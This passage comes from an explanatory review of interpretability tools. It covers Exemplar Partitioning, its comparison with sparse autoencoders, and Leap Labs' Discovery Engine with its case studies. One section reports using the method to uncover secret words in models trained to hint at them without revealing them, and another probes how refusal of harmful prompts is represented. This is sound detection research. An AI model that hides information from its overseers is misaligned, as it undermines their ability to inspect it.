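Attribution beat after-the-fact reasons, but only when it pointed to a whole sentence. This casts some doubt on PIZZA's usual output, a heatmap of single tokens, although Hong and Roth used a different attribution tool and did not test human readers. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its value seems to come from what it reveals about the passage rather than the model, since Llama's reasoning still added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of the other two models.

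### How Exemplar Partitioning works

Unlike PIZZA, which treats the model as a black box, Exemplar Partitioning (EP) needs access to the model's internals. It runs text through a model, collects the activations at one layer, and sorts them into regions. Researchers can then label a region by looking at the text that produced its activations, or by decoding its vector into the tokens it most resembles. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the procedure.

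It starts with centring. Activations at a given layer share a large common component, which makes them all point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for instance, are only about 11 degrees apart, but if one subtracts their shared part, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. EP estimates a centre $\mu$ from a calibration sample, subtracts it from each activation $a$, and scales the result to length 1:

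$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert} .$$

The distance between two activations is then 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.

The user chooses a percentile $p$, and EP sets its distance threshold so that about $p$% of pairs of calibration activations are closer together than the threshold. A low percentile gives many narrow regions. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $p = 1$ gives 5,796 regions and $p = 8$ gives 226.

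EP then streams text through the model. If an activation lies within the threshold of its nearest exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the permanent exemplar of a new region. The process stops when a full batch of activations (16,384 in the main runs) creates no new region.

Suppose five centred activations lie in a plane at angles of 0, 10, 50, 55 and 30 degrees, arrive in that order, and the threshold is 22 degrees. The activation at 0 starts a region, and 10 joins it. The activation at 50 is too far away, so it starts a second region, which 55 joins. The activation at 30 is 30 degrees from the exemplar at 0 but only 20 from the exemplar at 50, so it joins the second region. The final regions are {0, 10} and {50, 55, 30}.

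If the activation at 30 degrees arrives first and the others keep their order, it starts a region. The activation at 0 is 30 degrees away, so it starts another. The activation at 10 joins the region at 0, which is nearer than the one at 30, and the activation at 50 joins the region at 30. The activation at 55 is 25 degrees from the nearest exemplar, so it starts a third region. The same data now form the regions {30, 50}, {0, 10} and {55}. The boundaries have also moved, so a new activation at 50 degrees would join the region at 55.

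Rumbelow cannot remove this dependence on order, but she can estimate which regions it affects most. Regions with many members pointing in similar directions tend to reappear when she shuffles the stream. She scores each region by $\log_{10}(n c^2)$, where $n is the number of members and $c$ is the length of the average of their unit vectors. The top fifth of regions by this score had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts in reshuffled runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth.

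The method anchors each region to its first activation rather than to a running average. Rumbelow found that averages drifted as regions grew, often until a few regions absorbed most of the stream. A fixed exemplar also stays linked to the prompt that produced it, which makes it possible to match regions between different models.

### How it compares with sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for finding interpretable structure in activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a set of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

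$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i , \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0 .$$

An SAE can represent a French legal text as the sum of two features, "French" and "legal". EP puts each activation in a single region. It can also list the nearest few regions, but an activation close to two regions is not necessarily the sum of two features.

Developers fix the number of directions in an SAE before they train it, whereas an EP dictionary grows until more data adds no new regions. Its size is therefore a rough measure of the data. With the same calibration, chat text produced 58, 73 and 89 regions at layers 4, 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, while code produced 44, 42 and 42.

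The two methods mostly pick out different things. Rumbelow compared EP with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, by checking whether the same tokens scored highest. At the most favourable resolution, about one EP region in five had a close match among the SAE's features. No EP dictionary matched more than 6.7% of the SAE's features. The lack of a match does not prove that either method missed a concept, since the same concept may appear in several regions or features.

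Assigning each token to one region also loses information. Rumbelow trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment or topic, from region assignments alone. They reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations when there were 203 regions, and 90.5% when there were 20,295.

The main comparison uses AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". Each concept comes with 144 labelled training texts, half of which contain it, and 72 test texts. EP builds its dictionary without labels. Rumbelow then uses the training texts to pick the region that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and scores each test text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and that region. The result is an AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than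 a random text without it, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Use of the concept labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean and Probe | Fit a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| EP, average of each region's members | Choose a region for each concept | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Train a classifier on word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE-A | Choose an SAE feature for each concept | 0.911 |
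| EP, exemplars | Choose a region for each concept | 0.832 |
| SAE with the feature already paired to the concept | None | 0.755 |

In May 2026 Rumbelow reported a score of 0.881 for EP, slightly below SAE-A, the best SAE baseline. In the revised paper, EP scores 0.937, above SAE-A. Both EP scores are for $p = 1$ and about 3.6 million activations, so the gain seems to come from how Rumbelow uses the dictionary rather than how she builds it. The revised test represents each region by the average of its members and selects regions by the same rule that SAE-A uses for features. With exemplars instead of averages, the same dictionary scores only 0.832. The best result therefore relies on vectors that the model may never produce, and Rumbelow had anchored the regions on exemplars partly to avoid such vectors.

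EP's lead over SAE-A does not depend on a single setting, since EP beat it at four of the five resolutions with averages, though at only one with exemplars. The bag-of-words score is a better reason for caution. Counting words gets 0.931, so a method can do well on AxBench by detecting vocabulary, and EP's 0.937 is little evidence that it has found how the model represents a concept.

EP's advantage in efficiency is clearer. Building its dictionary took no gradient descent and about 1,100 times fewer tokens than the four billion used to train the comparable SAE. The reduction in computation may be smaller, because EP also has to calculate distances to all its exemplars. This efficiency matters most for models with no public SAE.

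### Hidden words and the effect of instruction tuning

Rumbelow also tried EP on 21 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. She looked for regions that the trained model's activations entered and the original model's did not, then decoded each region into tokens. In 17 models, one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens. For "book" and "song", she found only related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these two, the method worked for 19 of the 21 models and failed for "rock" and "salt".

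However, she knew each model's secret when she picked its region, which a real investigator would not. When she looked only at the two regions whose use had increased most in the trained model, she found the secret in 13 of the 21. She also gave another model the tokens from the top region and had it guess the word. The tokens helped it guess "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made it worse at guessing "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the top region decoded to "Sure" and "OK". The results also depended on the layer. "Gold" ranked first or second at layers 28 to 36 but 89,424th at layer 40.

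Another experiment examined instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Rumbelow took 1,176 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, built dictionaries from the activation at the last token of each, and counted how many harmful prompts fell into regions with no harmless ones. In the base models, the share of harmful prompts in such regions was between 2% and 23% for Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer, and reached 53% in the middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. After instruction tuning, it was 99% for Gemma and 100% for Llama at their best layers.

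The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so their wording alone might have separated them. Rumbelow checked this by clustering the prompts by words and word pairs into about as many groups. Only 27% of the harmful prompts fell in groups containing only harmful prompts. The two tuned models also organise the harmful prompts in similar ways. Rumbelow took the exemplar prompt of each harmful Gemma region, found the Llama region that contained it, then found the Gemma region that contained that Llama region's exemplar prompt. At one pair of layers, this returned to the starting region for 25 of 37 regions, compared with about three when she re-paired the prompts at random.

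### Can one region hold a whole concept?

A commenter on LessWrong worried that EP might split a concept across regions. One region might combine happiness with yellow and sunshine, and another might combine it with delicious food. Each would distinguish happy text from sad text, but neither would contain all of the model's "happiness". The commenter also asked why anyone needs an unsupervised method if supervised ones find examples and directions just as well while using few resources.

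Rumbelow replied that the model might have two representations of happiness, and that a method that merged them would then give a tidier but less accurate picture. Supervised methods find only what researchers think to label. A detector trained on known kinds of harmfulness could work well on every test its makers devise and still miss a kind nobody had thought of.

Her reply shows that a split can be correct, but not how to tell a correct split from one that EP introduced. A toy experiment in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that the problem is real. Rumbelow used prompts such as "40 (blue) red", in which yellow could appear in the brackets but never at the end. At a coarse setting, EP produced one region for red and one for blue. At a finer setting, it produced four regions and divided yellow between one for prompts ending in red and one for prompts ending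 in blue. Yellow never had its own region. In more natural text, a concept that is always in the background could likewise be hidden in regions named after other concepts.

The commenter proposed that EP create a new exemplar only when an activation lies well beyond the joining threshold, and skip any activation in between. That would keep regions further apart, but the results would still depend on the order of the activations. In the five-angle example, requiring new exemplars to be at least 33 degrees away gives two regions in the original order and only one if the 30-degree angle comes first.

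Rumbelow also acknowledges that she has not compared cosine distance with alternatives. Cosine distance ignores the length of an activation, so EP cannot represent a feature that depends on length. The stopping rule shows only that one batch added nothing, and she did not tune it. She describes most of the experiments beyond AxBench as small and exploratory. She thinks the best tests are causal ones, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes what the model does. Her experiments on refusal suggest that some regions affect whether a model declines harmful requests, but she calls her causal results so far "by no means conclusive".

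## The Discovery Engine: finding patterns in scientific data

The Discovery Engine uses a model to learn about the data it was trained on, whereas PIZZA and Exemplar Partitioning explain the model itself. If a network predicts an outcome well for cases outside its training data, the inputs must contain information about that outcome, and someone who extracts the network's rule may find a pattern that people have missed. But good prediction doesn't show that the rule is new or that acting on it would change the outcome.

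### A pattern that simple tests miss

Suppose a plant thrives only if it gets exactly one of two treatments, A and B, and a botanist gives each combination to 25 plants.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 of 25 thrive | 25 of 25 thrive |
| With A | 25 of 25 thrive | 0 of 25 thrive |

Half of the plants with A thrive, and so do half of those without it. The same is true of B, so each treatment looks useless on its own. But the pair predicts every outcome. If A and B are 1 for treated plants and 0 for the others, the rule is

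$$y = A + B - 2AB .$$

A linear regression without the product term $AB$ can do no better than predict 0.5 for every plant, while a small neural network can represent the rule exactly.

With two treatments, the botanist could read the table, but one model that Leap Labs trained on plant data had 35 inputs, which make 595 pairs and 6,545 triples. Testing them all would produce false positives. Even if none of the 595 pairs had any effect, about 30 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

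### How the engine works

The engine takes a table and a target (the column to explain). It fills in missing values, removes duplicates, rescales numbers and converts categories into columns of zeros and ones. According to the company's white paper, *The Discovery Engine*, the engine needs only hundreds of rows.

Next, the engine trains many models, including linear regressions, boosted decision trees and neural networks, and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. It trains every model from scratch, because a pre-trained model could bring in patterns from other data.

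The engine then extracts patterns. Foxabbott and colleagues define a pattern as a set of conditions on some of the inputs that implies something about the target, such as a higher average or a wider spread. In the plant example, "A present, B absent" would be such a set of conditions. According to *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization* (Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the engine ranks the inputs by importance, picks out representative training examples, generates artificial inputs that push the prediction to an extreme, and looks for the smallest changes that alter the prediction. In its pitch at the AI Conference, the company called its interpretability algorithms proprietary, which limits how far outsiders can check this step.

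The engine compares each pattern with the data. It labels a pattern a "discovery" if the data support it and a "hypothesis" if the model is extrapolating. The 2025 papers describe a check against the original dataset, which includes rows that the model learned from. Leap Labs now describes a stricter test for its product, using a hold-out set and p-values corrected for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The usual correction sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

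$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the share of false findings one will tolerate. If only one of 595 pairs is real and $q$ is 0.05, that pair generally needs a p-value below about 0.00008. When the test data played no part in the search, $m$ need only count the patterns that reach the test. Otherwise it should count every pattern that the search considered.

Finally, language models compare the surviving patterns with published research, and the engine ranks them by novelty. A "novel" label is therefore only as reliable as the literature search. Rumbelow's 2025 essay on scientific discovery puts the accuracy of AI literature tools at 80–90%.

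### The case for starting from data

That essay explains why the engine leaves the literature until last. Rumbelow argues that many published papers are wrong, so an AI system that starts from papers inherits their mistakes. Her examples include knowledge graphs, which link drugs, genes and diseases mentioned in papers. She puts the typical error rate in extracting these items at 10%. If each link has that chance of being wrong, about a third of four-link chains contain an error. She credits one such graph with leading to baricitinib, now an approved COVID treatment, but notes that only six of the graph's 378 candidate drugs acted strongly on the target protein. She also worries that automated "AI scientists" will flood preprint servers with papers that look right but are wrong.

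She would rather begin with measurements. One of her examples is a robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture about six times better than the one it started from. It did this partly by testing extreme pH conditions that chemists tend to skip.

Rumbelow recommends language models for writing, routine code and some kinds of reasoning, and data-driven methods for everything else. According to Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*, a machine-written summary, she said in a talk that language models hallucinate and overgeneralise when they analyse raw scientific data on their own, but do much better with a tool such as the Discovery Engine.

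Later evidence supports the distinction between models with and without tools, though the tool does not have to be hers. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes a team of language-model agents and tests it on 20 tasks that each pair a dataset with a question. A model that answered without analysing the data scored about 70 out of 100 on nine tasks, where it could echo the question, and about 1.5 on the other eleven. The second score is low partly because the researchers grouped the tasks by whether this model could solve them. But the agents, which write and run analyses, solved several of the eleven outright.

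*Kosmos* (2025) describes a more ambitious system that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Three of its reported discoveries matched findings in manuscripts it had not accessed during the run, and four were new. Kosmos relies heavily on the literature, which Rumbelow advises against, and still produced new results. Her doubts about language models working alone are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, which can run their own analyses.

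Her worry about plausible errors has held up better. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks drawn from published studies, says that scientists still lack a principled way to test the claims of automated research systems. The same gap affects Leap Labs' claim, made in its advertising, that Disco finds patterns that "correlation analysis and LLMs miss". The company's own benchmark compares the engine with models from published studies and includes no language-model agents.

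### The company's benchmark

For that benchmark, Foxabbott and colleagues took five published studies that had used machine learning, prepared each dataset to match the original design, and compared the engine's best model with the study's best. Where a study had several targets, the table gives the average.

| Study topic | Measure | Published model | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C diagnosis | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
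| Concrete strength | Typical error (RMSE; lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs, 4 targets | R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone levels, 15 targets | R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

The engine did better on 19 of the 22 targets. The ozone result is the most convincing, with an improvement on 14 of 15 targets. For hearing loss, the engine was very slightly more accurate but had a worse AUROC, 0.895 against 0.947.

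The engine's error of 0.28 on the concrete data looks too low. The published model's error is 3.26 megapascals (MPa), and repeated tests of a single concrete mix usually differ by more than 0.28 MPa. The paper gives no unit for the engine's figure. It may be in standard deviations, if the engine rescaled the strengths to a standard deviation of 1, as it does with numerical inputs. In the concrete dataset most often used for such work, 0.28 standard deviations is nearly 5 MPa, which would be worse than the published model. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

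The benchmark measures how well the engine's models predict, not how many of the extracted patterns are true. The paper shows one or two patterns per dataset, most of which agree with earlier research. The main surprise comes from the hepatitis data, where a moderate level of one liver enzyme, ALP, is associated with lower risk on its own but sharply higher risk when another enzyme, AST, is high. Foxabbott and colleagues call this a potential unknown interaction but did not test it on new patients.

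The claims about the engine's speed come only from the company. It has advertised the engine as "100x faster than existing methods" and "hundreds of times faster than manual analysis". In the white paper, plant scientists in Montpellier say they would typically spend months scrolling through Excel to find what the engine found in under an hour. An ecologist who commented on the essay was shocked by this comparison, since statistical software was already widely used in ecology ten years earlier.

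### Roots, sea winds and T cells

The plant study is the best documented of the company's three cases. Faizi and colleagues, most of them at the Salk Institute in California or in Montpellier, studied how the small plant *Arabidopsis* balances two demands on its roots. Short routes from the root tips to the stem speed up transport, but they require more root. The team gave each root system a value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, according to which version of this sum its shape comes closest to minimising:

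$$\alpha \times (\text{total root length}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{travel distance}) .$$

A low $\alpha$ means the plant favours fast transport over saving material. The data came from more than 10,000 plants with different mutations and nutrient supplies. The team averaged about 180,000 measurements into about 12,000 before training.

As a check, the researchers first ran the engine on total root length, and it recovered known results, such as longer roots in plants moved to low nitrogen. For $\alpha$, it picked out the plant's age, a double mutant called hy5/chl1-5, and manganese. $\alpha$ fell as the manganese supply rose across eight treatments, and no other nutrient the team tested had this effect. Because the researchers set the manganese levels themselves, this is good evidence that manganese affects root shape. They then looked for the mechanism in two mutants, each lacking a manganese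 transport protein. Neither mutant's $\alpha$ differed from that of normal plants, so the mechanism remains unknown.

The company's pitch goes further than the preprint, claiming that "a novel combination of genotype and nutrient profile" dramatically improves root structures. The preprint treats the mutation and manganese as separate factors. The hy5/chl1-5 plants grew under different nitrate and phosphate levels, not different manganese levels, so the data cannot show whether the mutation and manganese interact. A lower $\alpha$ also means a different compromise, not a better root. The biologists outside Leap Labs ran the experiments and checked the patterns, but they co-wrote the preprint with four people from the company, so this was not independent confirmation.

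The meteorology study concerns the lowest few metres of air over the sea. The standard theory says that wind speed $u$ rises with height $z$. When the air is neither stabilised nor stirred by heat,

$$u(z) = \frac{u_*}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{z}{z_0} ,$$

where $u_*$ reflects the drag at the surface, $\kappa$ is about 0.4 and $z_0$ measures the surface's roughness. Foxabbott, Mckee-Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery*, used 81,036 ten-minute averages from buoys off California and Florida. In 19.8% of them, the wind was slower at about 5 metres than at about 3 metres.

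That headline figure is a simple count and needs no neural network. The engine's contribution was to find the conditions in which the reversals occur. It trained 103 models and chose one with an AUROC of 0.80 on test data. Within 3 kilometres of the coast, wind speed fell with height in 26.8% of observations when the wind blew from land and 16.8% when it blew from the sea. Beyond 12 kilometres, reversals were more common when the wind blew from the sea. Farther out, they were also more common when the wind was weak and the waves moved fast relative to it.

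All these patterns matched mechanisms that meteorologists had already described. The search also drew on earlier ideas, because the team built inputs such as wind from land, distance to the coast and the ratio of wave speed to wind speed before running the engine. The pitch calls the result "strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption of the field". The paper is more modest, noting that the theory was not developed for offshore conditions and that earlier studies had found similar departures from it. Two of the paper's authors work at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, so outside experts took part. Other researchers, who measured wind from a coastal tower, have also found that the theory's assumptions often fail, which supports the general point but not the engine's specific patterns.

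The only support for the immunology claim is the company's own statement. According to Summify, Rumbelow said the engine had found new markers that predict which T-cell receptors react to tumours. The summary doesn't identify the markers, the dataset or any collaborator.

### Patterns are not causes

Another commenter on the essay objected to the whole approach. We can learn about the world from a model's explanation only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the model correctly describes the process that produced the data. The commenter thought the first condition was almost certainly not met and the second probably not, since models often fail on data unlike their training data. The concrete benchmark illustrates the difficulty. The published model's most influential inputs were age, the water-to-cement ratio, slag and water. Those of the engine's model were the aggregate-to-cement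 ratio, the ratio of coarse to fine aggregate, and slag. Foxabbott and colleagues attribute the difference to their model's higher accuracy, but someone who wants stronger concrete would change different things depending on which model they used.

A real pattern can also mislead. Suppose a gardener fertilises 40 of 50 plants by a window but only 10 of 50 in the shade. The fertiliser has no effect, but 80% of the window plants thrive, compared with 20% of those in the shade. Then 34 of the 50 fertilised plants thrive, but only 16 of the 50 unfertilised ones. If nobody recorded the light, a model will learn that fertiliser predicts success, and the pattern will hold for new plants from the same gardener.

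The wind data may have a similar problem. With a typical roughness for open sea, the theory predicts only about 5% more wind at 5 metres than at 3 metres. In weak wind, the expected difference may be so small that measurement error often reverses its sign. Weak wind also raises the ratio of wave speed to wind speed, even if the waves are unchanged. Measurement error could therefore produce some of the pattern that Foxabbott and colleagues attribute to waves pushing on the air. Their p-values, some as small as $10^{-130}$, don't rule this out, and they overstate the evidence because successive ten-minute averages from one buoy are not independent.

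The commenter suggested several safeguards. Repeating the analysis on different subsets of the data and with different models can expose patterns that depend on chance, and comparing several interpretability methods can expose errors in an explanation. Researchers can also add an artificial column, made after the data were collected, that correlates with the target but cannot cause it. If the method ranks that column as important, it is not isolating causes. The commenter wrote that the best approach is to begin with synthetic data whose causes are known and see whether the method recovers them.

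The engine already does part of this by training many models and using several interpretability techniques. But the benchmark and the two case-study papers report no test on synthetic data. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) shows what such a test might look like. It tests AI agents on data generated from known causal mechanisms, and recommends that later tests use new mechanisms rather than more data from the published ones.

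Passing such a test would show that the method can work, but it would not reveal a missing variable in a real dataset. The gardener's mistake about the fertiliser could appear in every run and under every method. To find it, someone would have to record the light or assign the fertiliser at random. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that discovery requires reusable explanations of how things work as well as accurate predictions. The manganese result comes closer to this standard than the wind result because the biologists controlled the nutrient, but it still lacks a mechanism. Foxabbott and colleagues advise treating the engine's outputs on wind patterns as hypotheses that need physical validation.
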